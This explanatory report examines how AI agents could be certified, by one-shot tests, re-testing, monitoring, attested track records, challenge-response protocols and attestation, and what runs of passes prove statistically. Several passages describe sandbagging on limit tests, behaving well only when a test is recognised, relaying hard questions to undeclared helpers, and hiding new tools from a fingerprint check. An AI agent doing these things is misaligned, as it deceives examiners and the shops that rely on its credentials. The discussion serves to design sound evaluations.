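# Certifying AI agents by repeated demonstration or by track record

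## What a credential for an AI agent claims, and four ways to earn one

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a language model to carry out a task over several steps on someone's behalf. Unlike a simple chatbot, it acts on other systems as well as producing text, so it might book a flight, repair a program or answer a customer's complaint. Companies increasingly deal with agents that belong to somebody else. A shop may rent one from a software vendor, or one firm's agent may place an order with another's. These companies usually know little about the quality of the agents they deal with. One proposed remedy is a credential, a signed statement about what an agent can do or how well it behaves. The issuer can base that statement on an examination of the agent or on a record of its work.

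### The agent as the unit of certification

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists eight components of an agent: the language model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols through which it communicates, the controls on what it may do, and the logging of what it did. Engineers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness.

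For example, a vendor might build and run an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Its instructions contain the shop's refund policy, one tool looks up orders, another sends payments, and its memory holds notes on earlier customers. The agent may approve refunds of up to $100 and must pass anything larger to an employee. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, includes a similar sample test. The agent has to verify the customer's identity, process a refund of no more than 100 and send a confirmation, and the grader checks the final state of the records to see whether the refund went through.

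A score for the model alone tells the shop little about this agent. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, the model Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a data-collection benchmark, where two leading models both scored 97.5 and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold made every decision that mattered, and the scorer graded the form of the answer, not its content. When the researchers gave the decisions to the models and compared the answers with the truth, the scores of eight models ranged from zero to 0.974.

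Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, put the problem in statistical terms, using 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They calculated how far a ranking would survive a change in test conditions:

Eρ² = σ²ₒ / (σ²ₒ + σ²_δ)

Here σ²ₒ is the variance from real differences between the things ranked, and σ²_δ is the variance from everything else that could reorder them. For complete systems, meaning a fixed model in a fixed scaffold, the coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994. For the underlying models, it was between 0.148 and 0.841. Unlimited similar tasks would have raised the models' coefficient by at most 0.097, so a longer examination does not fix a certificate that names the model when it should name the complete system.

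The scaffold does not always matter this much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved pass rates by only 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest gap was statistically distinguishable from zero. The number of tokens (units of text processed) per solved task still differed by up to a factor of 40. An issuer cannot know in advance how much the scaffold will matter, and naming the whole system takes almost no effort. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends reporting the model, harness version, test environment and dataset version with every published result.

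Deciding when an altered agent has become a different one is harder. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose a certificate for one combination of model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A change to any of them can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then apply again, perhaps by a faster route if the change is minor. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, automates part of this. His certificate contains a hash of the agent's tools (a short fingerprint that changes whenever the tools do), and the system refuses access if the fingerprint no longer matches. Without such a check, he points out, an agent certified for writing code can acquire a web browser from a plug-in market and keep its credentials. Zhou deliberately leaves memory out of the fingerprint. If every new memory voided the certificate, an agent that learns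 from its work would soon lose it. But exempting memory means the refund agent can accumulate a year of notes on customers and still count as the agent that passed.

A related difficulty is that copies of the same agent may behave differently. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, distinguish an agent from an agent instance, which has its own user, history, tools and memory. Two shops that rent the same refund agent have two instances. A credential therefore needs binding, the assurance that the agent tested is the agent now in use.

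### Issuer, holder and relying party

The vocabulary of credentials comes from identity documents. In the World Wide Web Consortium standard *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), an issuer makes claims about a subject, a holder keeps and presents the credential, and a verifier receives it. The verifier is also called the relying party because it acts on the claims. In the refund example, a testing laboratory might be the issuer, the vendor holds the credential on its agent's behalf, and the shop relies on it.

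A shop that verifies the credential can confirm that the laboratory issued it and that nobody has altered or revoked it. Under the standard, verification does not establish that the claims are true, so the shop still has to judge the issuer and the method. *AgentDID* (2026), a design for agent identities, includes a sample credential with an overall score of 0.785 out of 1 on a benchmark called AgentBench, four partial scores, a link to a report and a fingerprint of the dataset. Cryptography can protect these scores from tampering, but it does not make them a good guide to how well an agent handles refunds.

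Some statements about an agent come only from its operator. In one widely used protocol, the operator publishes an "Agent Card" that lists the agent's name, address, skills and login requirements, but not how often it fails. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that operators write these cards and no third party confirms them.

### Capability, reliability and limits

A *capability claim* is that the agent can do a task, for example that a refund agent can read a request, find the order, apply the policy and send the right payment. A *reliability claim* is that the agent's failure rate stays below a stated maximum, for example that it decides wrongly in no more than one request in 200. A *limit claim* is that the agent cannot or will not do something, for example that it never approves more than $100.

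The same test results can support the claim that an agent is capable and undermine the claim that it is reliable. Anthropic's guide gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. The probability that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, which is excellent evidence of capability. The probability that it succeeds all three times is 0.75³, or about 42%, and a shop's customers would notice the failures. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

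Limits need separate treatment because an average hides the worst case. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent may behave safely 99% of the time and do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. A single mistaken payment of $50,000 by a refund agent does more damage than years of wrongly refusing one customer in 200.

Each kind of claim also needs different evidence. One genuine success shows that an agent has a capability. A claim that it stays within a limit is harder to prove, because one violation refutes it and no number of well-behaved runs proves it. The evidence needed for a limit also depends on whether the issuer means that the agent cannot exceed it or will not. If the payment tool rejects any amount over $100, the issuer can inspect the tool. If the limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the claim is about how the agent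 will behave in every situation it might meet, and Chan and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet give useful bounds on whether an agent will ever violate a safety constraint. Even when the tool enforces the limit, the claim needs careful wording, since an agent could send three payments of $90 for a single order.

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic study of agents that act through their users' accounts, argues that certification should cover whether an agent completes the task, stays within its authorised limits, and leaves a record others can review. It also argues that certification should be specific to the task, and stricter where an action is irreversible or costs money. On that view, a certificate for refunds would not qualify an agent to cancel orders.

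### Four ways of earning a credential

A *one-shot test* is a single examination before deployment with no later check. The laboratory gives the refund agent 200 invented requests and certifies the result. *Periodic re-testing* repeats the examination with fresh requests at fixed intervals or after a declared change. In the renewal procedure of Feng and colleagues, for example, an outside body runs private tests each time the developer alters the agent.

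Under *continuous monitoring*, someone measures the agent's real work as it happens and sets a condition that triggers an alarm, such as a rise in the share of refunds that employees later reverse. IMDA recommends monitoring and continued testing after deployment, and a review whenever the model, the tools or the business context changes. An *attested track record* is a record of past work signed by someone who vouches for it. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) gives the example of a marketplace that signs credentials for an agent selling there.

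| | What the examiner sees | When | What ends the credential's validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot test | Performance on tasks the examiner chose | Once, before deployment | An expiry date, if the issuer set one |
| Periodic re-testing | Performance on fresh tasks | At intervals, or after a declared change | A failed or missed re-test |
| Continuous monitoring | Real work, through logs and outcomes | Throughout deployment | An alarm |
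| Attested track record | Records of work already done | After the fact | Withdrawal by the signer, or a new agent under the old name |

"Repeated" and "demonstrated" are separate properties. In a demonstration, the agent performs a task in front of an examiner, rather than someone stating that it has done so. A one-shot test is a demonstration that nobody repeats. A record of 40,000 refunds shows repetition, but it may contain no demonstration if the marketplace merely signed the vendor's own figures. Periodic re-testing has both properties. Monitoring is harder to classify, because the observer watches the work but customers set the tasks. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a signed transcript of a test that others can re-run, which moves a written record some way towards a demonstration.

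### Sandbagging, assisted passes and drift

*Sandbagging* is performing below one's ability on a test, either as the agent's own strategy or because someone trained it to. Suppose the laboratory wants evidence for the $100 limit, so in a closed copy of the shop it tells the refund agent to get $500 to a customer by any route. The agent could split the payment but reports that it found no way. An agent that honestly didn't think of splitting the payment might produce an identical transcript. The difference is that the sandbagging agent could have succeeded, while the honest one would still fail even if it had every reason to succeed. The test itself may also be faulty. According to Anthropic's guide, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than the model incapable.

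The reverse problem is an agent that behaves well only during the test. This requires *evaluation awareness*, the ability to tell a test from real use, which an agent can have without saying so or acting on it. The refund agent might notice that all the customers have invented addresses, apply the policy strictly to them, and then give way to insistent customers in the real shop. If it does worse in the shop only because real customers' messages are more muddled than those in the test, it has concealed nothing, and the examiner chose unrepresentative tasks.

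An *assisted pass* is a pass obtained with undeclared help that will be absent in deployment. For example, during the examination the vendor might route difficult refund requests to an employee, who types the answers. A fixed rule that calculates the refund and ships with the product does not make a pass assisted, because the rule is part of the agent. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" in which a person stands by to help and records every intervention. A pass in that evaluation is not an assisted pass, because the help is declared. An examiner's carelessness is also not enough to make a pass assisted. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a test whose correct answers were in a file the agent could read. The surviving record did not show that the agent had used them, so the examination was defective, but it is uncertain whether the pass was assisted.

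*Drift* is a change in the agent's underlying pattern of behaviour after it was tested, whatever the cause. The model's developer may release an update, the shop may reword its policy, or the agent's notes may fill up with cases in which customers who mentioned a lawyer got refunds. If the refund agent now pays anyone who mentions a lawyer, it has drifted, even though nobody intended it. A single wrong refund is not drift, because an agent certified at one error in 200 will still make errors, sometimes two in a morning.

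These definitions suggest which claims each problem should harm most. Sandbagging should mainly threaten limit claims, because an issuer infers that an agent cannot do a task from its failure to do it. Assisted passes should threaten capability claims. Drift should threaten reliability claims, though a newly installed tool could also suddenly invalidate a limit claim. An agent that behaves differently for the examiner could undermine both reliability and limit claims. Experiments and field measurements would have to show whether agents actually fail in these ways.

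### The case for demonstration and the case for history

*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) recommends both approaches for dealing with unfamiliar agents.

 

A party that meets an unfamiliar agent can test it on problems with known answers before trusting it with anything. Over time, parties can also pool their experience into reputation scores, which reveal agents that pass fixed tests but fail in actual use.

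Supporters of demonstration can point out that the examiner picks the tasks, so the vendor cannot present only those its agent does well. Demonstration also provides freshness, the assurance that evidence was produced recently and not replayed. Chan and colleagues observe that claims about an agent's future behaviour may become outdated the longer it operates, and a new examination addresses this. A new agent with no track record can also take one. A shop that distrusts every issuer can still run its own tests, though this costs more.

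A track record can reveal faults that an examination misses. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 refunds has about a 2% chance of appearing in a 200-case test, but a busy shop will meet it within months. IMDA warns that some failures, especially among several agents working together, may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. A track record also comes from serving real customers, so an agent can't earn a good one by behaving well only when it recognises a test. However, the record has to belong to the agent that presents it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that reputation depends on persistent identity, because an agent with a bad past could otherwise return under a new name.

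## What challenge-and-response protocols prove

Computer security has long used challenge-and-response protocols to check that whoever presents a credential is its rightful holder. A bank card, a phone or a website can prove to a stranger that it holds a particular secret by answering a question nobody could have prepared for. Several designs from 2026 apply this method to AI agents, and some aim to prove skills as well as identity.

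### Proof of possession

The secret is usually a private key, a very large number that its owner never reveals. Software signs messages with the private key and checks the signatures with a matching public key, which anyone may have. If the signature scheme is sound, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

Suppose the refund agent's credential contains a public key, and the shop wants to know whether the agent now asking for access is the one the credential describes. The exchange has four steps:

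1. The shop generates a long random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent's software signs the nonce with the private key and returns the signature.
3. The shop uses the public key in the credential to check that the signature is valid and covers the nonce it has just sent.
4. The shop accepts or refuses the agent and never uses that nonce again.

Someone who records this exchange gets a valid signature on one nonce. The shop will send a different nonce next time, so the recorded signature will fail at step 3. In contrast, anyone who overhears a password can use it again.

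The shop learns that something with access to the private key replied after the shop asked. It does not learn whether the agent handles refunds well, whether it is honest, or whether its software has changed since the test. The language model is normally not involved in the exchange, because the software around it holds the key and signs the reply. A vendor could therefore replace the model and still pass the next check. Zhou makes the same point about signed work, noting that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run any model, sign the output and pass every signature check.

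A key also does not identify a single running copy. Otsuka and colleagues point out that anyone with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run many copies at once, and that only a link to particular hardware can enforce uniqueness. If the vendor installs the same private key in 50 copies of the refund agent, all 50 can answer the shop's challenge.

### Repeating a proof and repeating a test

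For a modern signature, one exchange is enough, since the chance of guessing a valid answer is negligible. Other identification schemes depend on repetition. In a typical one, the party proving its identity first commits itself to a value, and the checker then tosses a coin and asks one of two questions. Someone who knows the secret can answer either question. A cheat can prepare for one of them but not both, and so survives each round with probability 1/2. The probability of surviving 20 rounds is

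(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576

or just under one in a million. The honest party passes every round, so extra rounds cost it nothing except time.

A skill test differs from a challenge-and-response protocol because even a good agent can fail some tasks. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, and its successes are independent, it passes all 20 tasks with probability p²⁰. This is about 0.01 for a mediocre agent with p = 0.80 and about 0.36 for a good agent with p = 0.95, so an examiner who demands a perfect score will reject the good agent almost two times in three. Extending the test to 40 tasks lowers the good agent's chance of a perfect score to about 0.13. The examiner therefore has to tolerate some failures, and then needs more tasks to tell the two agents apart.

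The probabilities also come from different sources. In the identification scheme, the 1/2 comes from the checker's coin flip and applies to every cheat, including one who has studied the protocol. In a skill test, the 0.80 or 0.95 is an unknown property of the agent and depends on the mix of tasks. If the refund agent mishandles every request written in Portuguese, an exam with no Portuguese requests will miss the fault however long it runs.

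An agent's skill can also decline slightly, which a key's ability to sign does not, even if a thief steals the key. An agent's success rate can fall from 0.95 to 0.90 after a software update, and an examiner may need hundreds of tasks to notice. An issuer that repeats a key proof therefore confirms an exact fact again, while one that repeats a skill test makes a new estimate of a success rate that may have changed.

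Challenge-and-response tests cannot establish that someone lacks a key or a skill. Anyone who holds a key can pretend not to by sending a wrong answer, and an agent can hide a skill by deliberately performing badly, which is called sandbagging. These tests are therefore much better suited to showing what an agent can do than what it can't.

### Relay attacks and distance bounding

A fresh challenge rules out a recorded answer, but the party being tested can still pass the challenge to someone else. In the traditional example, a beginner plays two chess grandmasters by post, as White against one and Black against the other. By copying each grandmaster's moves to the other, the beginner is sure to win one game or draw both. Car thieves use the same trick against keyless entry. One thief stands by the car and another near the owner's front door, and their radios relay the car's challenge to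 the key indoors and the key's answer back. The cryptography works, but the car's designers assumed that any key able to answer must be nearby.

In an agent examination, the vendor's software could forward each difficult refund request to a stronger model or to an employee. In a relay attack on a car, the owner is an unwitting victim, but here the vendor would run the relay itself. This makes the relay harder to prevent, because the examiner cannot count on the vendor to protect its own secrets.

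Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed the classical defence, distance bounding, in 1993. The checker sends a rapid series of random bits, and the other device must reply to each one immediately. If a reply arrives after time t, and the device needs time t₀ to compute it, the distance d between them satisfies

d ≤ c(t − t₀)/2

where c is the speed of light. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a reply that took 20 nanoseconds, after subtracting the computing time, came from no more than 3 metres away. A relay can add delay but cannot remove any. A distant device could try to send its replies early, before the challenge arrives, but it would then have to guess each bit, and 20 rounds would again leave it less than one chance in a million.

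Distance bounding depends on replies that take almost no computation, so that the measured time is mostly travel time. Language models are far too slow and irregular for this. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of 7.1 seconds per answer for an agent on a reading task. Forwarding a question to another continent adds a fraction of a second, which would be undetectable within the ordinary variation between answers. A time limit can still exclude a person who has to read and type, but it cannot exclude another model, which may well be faster than the agent taking the test.

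Improper forwarding is also hard to define, because many agents normally send every request to a model in a distant data centre. An examiner needs to distinguish remote services the vendor has declared from those it has not, but both can take the same time to reply.

### Web certificates

The certificates behind secure websites are the largest working system of repeated proof. Each certificate links a domain name, such as shop.example, to a public key. A company or nonprofit called a certificate authority issues the certificate, and web browsers rely on it.

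Many certificate authorities automate their checks of domain control with a protocol called ACME. The website's software requests a certificate, and the authority sends back a random token. The software publishes the token, with a fingerprint of its account key, at a set address on the website or in the domain's public records. If the authority finds it there, the applicant controlled the site or its records at that moment. When a visitor later connects, the web server signs fresh data from that connection with its private key. This proves to the visitor that the server holds the key at that time, but the visitor relies on the authority's earlier check for the link between the key and the domain.

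That older check can go out of date. For example, a company may let its domain lapse and still hold a valid certificate after someone else registers the name. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, an association of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. Twenty-five authorities voted in favour, five abstained and none opposed it (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC081v3*, 2025). Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. The change took effect on 16 May 2025 (Zacharopoulos, *Results of Review Period*, 2025).

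The ballot's main argument for shorter certificate lifetimes is that a certificate describes the facts when it is issued, and those facts become less reliable with time. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage when an authority issues a certificate improperly. An alternative is revocation, in which the authority cancels a bad certificate and browsers check for cancellations. The CA/Browser Forum considers revocation too unreliable to depend on alone. Authorities do not always revoke certificates on time, and browsers' queries can be slow or fail, whereas a certificate expires without anyone having to send a message.

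The rules limit how long a certificate can last and how old an earlier domain check can be when an authority reuses it to issue the certificate. The first three columns below come from the CA/Browser Forum's *Baseline Requirements for the Issuance and Management of Publicly-Trusted TLS Server Certificates* (2026). The last column adds the two limits to give the maximum age of the domain check when the certificate expires.

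| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of a reused domain check | Oldest possible check at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit authority that issues free certificates, is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its certificates have lasted 90 days by default since 2015. According to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*, it chose 90 days because that was short enough to encourage automation but long enough for people to renew by hand. Its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) sets a default of 64 days from 10 February 2027 and cuts the reuse of domain checks from 30 days to 10. In 2028 the default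 lifetime will fall to 45 days and the reuse period to seven hours, so almost every certificate will depend on a check made the same day. Subscribers can already choose certificates that last six days.

An issuer of agent credentials could easily copy the short lifetimes but miss the second limit, on the age of the evidence. If a laboratory renews the refund agent's credential every month but signs last year's test score each time, the new credential still relies on year-old evidence. Fresh evidence is also much cheaper to get for websites than for agents. A domain check is automatic and returns yes or no, while a test on 200 refund requests costs money to run and grade, and returns only an estimate of the agent's performance.

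Repeating a check from the same place does not stop an attacker who diverts internet traffic close to the certificate authority, because the attacker can intercept each request and supply the expected token. The web's rules therefore require authorities to repeat the check from other parts of the internet. The CA/Browser Forum currently requires at least four additional remote locations, rising to five on 15 December 2026, and the locations that confirm the result must span at least two of the world's regional internet registries. Examiners of agents could take a similar precaution by varying the accounts and networks they test from, since an agent may learn to recognise those they use often.

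A website can have a valid web certificate and still be dishonest. A fraudulent shop can get one for its own domain because it controls that domain.

### Remote attestation

A domain check does not reveal what software a server is running. Remote attestation is a way to prove that, with the help of hardware the operator cannot easily tamper with. As a computer starts, each stage of the software computes a hash of the next stage before running it. A security chip combines each hash with the value already in one of its registers:

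new value = hash(old value, new measurement)

Software can add to the register but cannot set it to an arbitrary value, so the final value depends on everything the computer loaded and the loading order. When a challenger sends a nonce, the chip signs the nonce and the register's value with a key that never leaves the chip.

In 2023, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a general architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS. A device called the *attester* produces evidence about itself. A *verifier* compares the evidence with reference values, such as the hashes of approved software versions, and reports the result to a *relying party*. The manufacturer of the device's chip usually vouches for the chip's key. The device can collect a result once and show it to many relying parties, like a passport, or each relying party can send the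 evidence to the verifier for its own background check.

RATS describes three ways to ensure freshness:

- A nonce shows that the device produced its evidence after the request, but every request needs its own exchange.
- A timestamp needs no exchange, but the relying party has to trust the device's clock.
- An epoch identifier is a value that a central service sends out at intervals, and devices include the latest one in their evidence. It suits large numbers of devices, but it only shows that the evidence dates from the current interval.

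All three date the evidence. Software that loads after the measurement can still change the system.

Attestation could show whether the running agent is the version that was tested. During the examination, the laboratory would hash the refund agent's model weights, instructions, tools and surrounding software, and write the hash into the credential. The shop would later send a nonce, receive a signed hash from the vendor's hardware and compare it with the one in the credential. A match would rule out the overnight replacement that checking the key alone would not reveal. The hardware could also release the agent's private key only to software with the right hash, so that every ordinary signature would be evidence that the tested version was running.

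The same technique could make it harder for a vendor to use hidden help. If the measured software can connect only to a declared list of services, the vendor cannot pass questions to an undeclared helper. This would be a stronger safeguard than a time limit, but somebody would still have to inspect the software and the listed services.

Attestation has several limits. Zhou notes that most companies offering language models over the internet do not provide the necessary hardware. If the refund agent's own software runs on a measured machine but calls a model elsewhere, the measurement covers the request to the model but not the model itself. An attacker can also relay attestation by forwarding the challenge from a compromised machine to a genuine one. The usual remedy is to include the key for the current connection in the signed evidence, so that only the measured machine can read the shop's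 messages. The hardware can also fail. In 2018, researchers used the Foreshadow attack to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key can sign false evidence.

A cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular output would avoid the need for special hardware. According to Zhou, one such method takes about 120 seconds per interaction, which is too slow for a refund desk.

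Even a perfect match identifies the software without predicting its behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues observe that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input, so even an accurate credential does not guarantee how the agent will behave. They make a similar criticism of the systems that cloud operators use to identify running programs. These systems can confirm that a client is communicating with a trusted process, but not what that process will do next.

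### Challenge-and-response designs for agents

The 2026 designs differ in what they try to establish. aCAPTCHA is meant to show that a visitor is an AI agent, whereas ordinary CAPTCHAs are meant to keep software out. Xu and colleagues intend it for services that admit only agents. They criticise earlier tests that asked visitors to compute a hash or list prime numbers, because a ten-line script can do either.

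In one challenge-and-response protocol, the visitor reads three dense technical passages in turn and answers a question about each within 15 seconds. The later passages refer indirectly to earlier findings, for example to the enzyme "previously identified as anomalous", so the visitor has to remember them. Passing therefore requires the visitor to act over the web, reason about a text and retain information.

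The researchers tested one agent, Claude Code, in 20 sessions. In 18 of them, every recorded answer arrived within the 15-second limit, but that count doesn't include whether the answers were correct. The server ended a session after a wrong answer, and it recorded only 47 of the 60 rounds that 20 complete sessions would have produced. If every session recorded at least its first round, at least seven must have stopped early, so no more than 13 can have passed. No people took the test, but the researchers calculated from published reading and typing speeds that a person would need at least 148 seconds for a passage of average length. That is far enough over the limit that an unaided person probably could not pass.

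The paper's security proof adds little to this, because it assumes what it concludes, that anything lacking one of the three abilities will almost always fail the challenge. Xu and colleagues also accept that they cannot exclude a person with suitable software, or a script that forwards the questions to a language model and has the tools to submit the answers. Their definition counts such a script as an agent. So a pass is evidence that, at that moment, something at the other end of the connection can read, remember and act quickly. The test involves no signed statement about the visitor, and it does not show that a visitor returning on Tuesday is the one that passed on Monday. The researchers therefore suggest combining it with an identity protocol.

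*AgentDID* begins by checking identity. The checking agent sends a nonce, and the other agent signs it together with its credentials. The checker looks up the agent's public key on a blockchain, verifies the signature and the nonce, and confirms that each credential comes from an issuer it trusts, belongs to this agent and has not expired. This is an ordinary proof of possession of a private key. The credentials contain facts that an issuer checked earlier, such as the agent's tools and benchmark scores, and the checker relies on the issuer's signature alone for these. The security proof assumes that issuers do their work correctly.

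*AgentDID* then adds two live checks. In the first, the agent must summarise a new piece of text, report the date and compute a hash of the text before a deadline. Success shows that a working system is available, but any helper could do the task for the agent, and an ordinary program could supply the date and the hash. The security proof leaves this possibility out of scope by defining readiness as externally observable behaviour. In the second check, both agents compute a hash of their conversation so far and compare the results. A match shows that the other agent has access to the same transcript, but not that its model will use it.

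The experiments measured speed and cost. The whole procedure took about 13.5 seconds with up to 50 pairs of agents running at once, and registering an identity cost an estimated $0.88. The researchers did not report any trials with agents that tried to cheat.

Zhou proposes capability-bound certificates, which deal with changes after the test by tying access to a fingerprint of the agent's tools. Each certificate also names a model and its version and limits what the agent may delegate. Checking a certificate takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so an operator can do it for every request.

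How much a fingerprint match proves depends on whether the tool is open-source or closed. An open-source tool's fingerprint covers its code, so any edit changes it. A closed tool's fingerprint covers only its public description, meaning the name, version and interface. A payment company could change how its service treats repeated payments without changing the description, and the fingerprint would still match. The fingerprint also does not cover the model. To detect a substituted model, Zhou relies on trusted hardware or on rerunning recorded inputs through the named model. Rerunning works badly for models that seldom give the same answer twice.

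Someone also has to report honestly which tools the agent has now. In a more private version of the scheme, the agent computes the current fingerprint itself and proves that it matches the certificate without revealing its list of tools. A compromised agent could leave its new web browser off the list and still produce a valid proof. A gateway that handles the agent's tool calls could compile the list independently, but that list would omit any tools the agent reaches by another route.

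Zhou also shows that checking one agent is not enough when several work in sequence. Suppose the refund agent relies on a fraud score from another company's agent, and nobody can verify how that agent produced the score. The shop may be able to prove that the refund agent ran the certified model on that score, but neither the shop nor any agent that later acts on the refund decision can trace the decision back to a verified source.

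## How much a run of passes shows, and for how long

A fingerprint can show that the shop is using the agent the laboratory tested, but not how often that agent makes mistakes. The laboratory has to estimate that by giving the agent tasks and counting failures. The best possible result is a run with no failures, and simple arithmetic shows how much such a run can prove.

### The bound from a clean run

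Suppose the refund agent fails each request with probability p, and its failures are independent. The probability that it passes n requests in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean run is very unlikely if p is large, so the laboratory can rule out large values. By convention, it rules out any value that gives the run less than a 5% chance. The upper limit on the failure rate is therefore the p for which

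(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

and solving this gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

It takes 299 straight passes to support a claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, and about 3,000 to support a claim of less than 0.1%. The shop allows no more than one wrong decision in 200, which takes 598 straight passes to support. Passing every request in a 200-request test supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, three times the shop's limit.

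If the laboratory decides beforehand to tolerate one failure, it needs 947 requests instead of 598. The extra requests may be worthwhile because an agent that errs once in 1,000 requests, a fifth of the rate the shop allows, has only a 55% chance of getting through 598 requests without a mistake.

The bound assumes that the tasks are independent draws from the agent's real workload. Suppose the laboratory writes 30 requests and makes ten near-copies of each by changing the names and amounts. If the near-copies of a request always pass or fail together, 300 passes give no more information than 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5% rather than 1%.

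Running the same 30 requests many times has a similar drawback. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two sources of error in an average pass rate. For M tasks with N attempts at each, the variance of the average is

(τ² + w/N) / M

where τ² is the variance in difficulty between tasks and w is the average variance from luck within a task. More attempts reduce only the second term. They also cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, which biases the average whatever its variance.

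A mix of test requests that is representative for one customer may be wrong for another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment, and that different users of the same program can see very different failure rates. A refund agent tested on requests from a shoe shop might do much worse for a ticket seller, whose customers ask about cancelled concerts. No sample, however large, shows how well an agent will serve customers if it behaves better for the examiner than for them.

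### Consistency on the same task

Repeating a task tests whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. The usual measure is *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k attempts at a task. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 and the attempts are independent, pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real attempts are often not independent. For example, a broken tool could make all eight fail together.

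Agents with the same average success rate can also differ widely in consistency. Two agents might each succeed in half of all attempts. If one always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its average pass^8 is 50%. If the other has an even chance on every task, its pass^8 is 0.4%.

Differences of this kind occur in practice. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, including refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Each model attempted each task 20 times with a simulated customer, and a program compared the final state of the records with the correct one. Five of the models show the range:

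| Model | Average success | pass^20 | Tasks solved every time | Sometimes | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 30.6% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

The researchers generally estimated pass^20 by raising each task's success rate to the 20th power, so a task with one or two failures still adds something to the score. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same average, but Astra is far more consistent. An issuer might be able to certify Astra for the kinds of task it always solves and exclude the rest. This would leave very little to certify for Kimi-K3, which solved most tasks on some attempts and failed them on others.

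The study also shows why the examiner has to check the database records. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended with a normal closing message after the agent had changed something in the database. An examiner who read only the conversations could count many of these failures as passes.

Other measurements also find large differences between runs. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the models' adjustable randomness set to zero where possible, and still found low consistency in all 15 models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that each model's score varied on between 18% and 46% of them. One Claude Sonnet model solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time. A single run could not have shown which tasks it solved reliably.

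Inconsistency is a useful warning sign even when the examiner has no answer key. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) analysed 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. When an agent used nearly the same tools in the same order each time, 90.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 61.2% when the order varied a lot. Changes in the details it passed to the tools made no clear difference to accuracy.

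An agent can also be consistently wrong. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents had no task in one category that they got right on all three attempts, and many of the failures recurred. Repeated runs show how stable an agent's behaviour is, but the examiner needs a correct grader to determine whether that behaviour is right.

### Very high reliability

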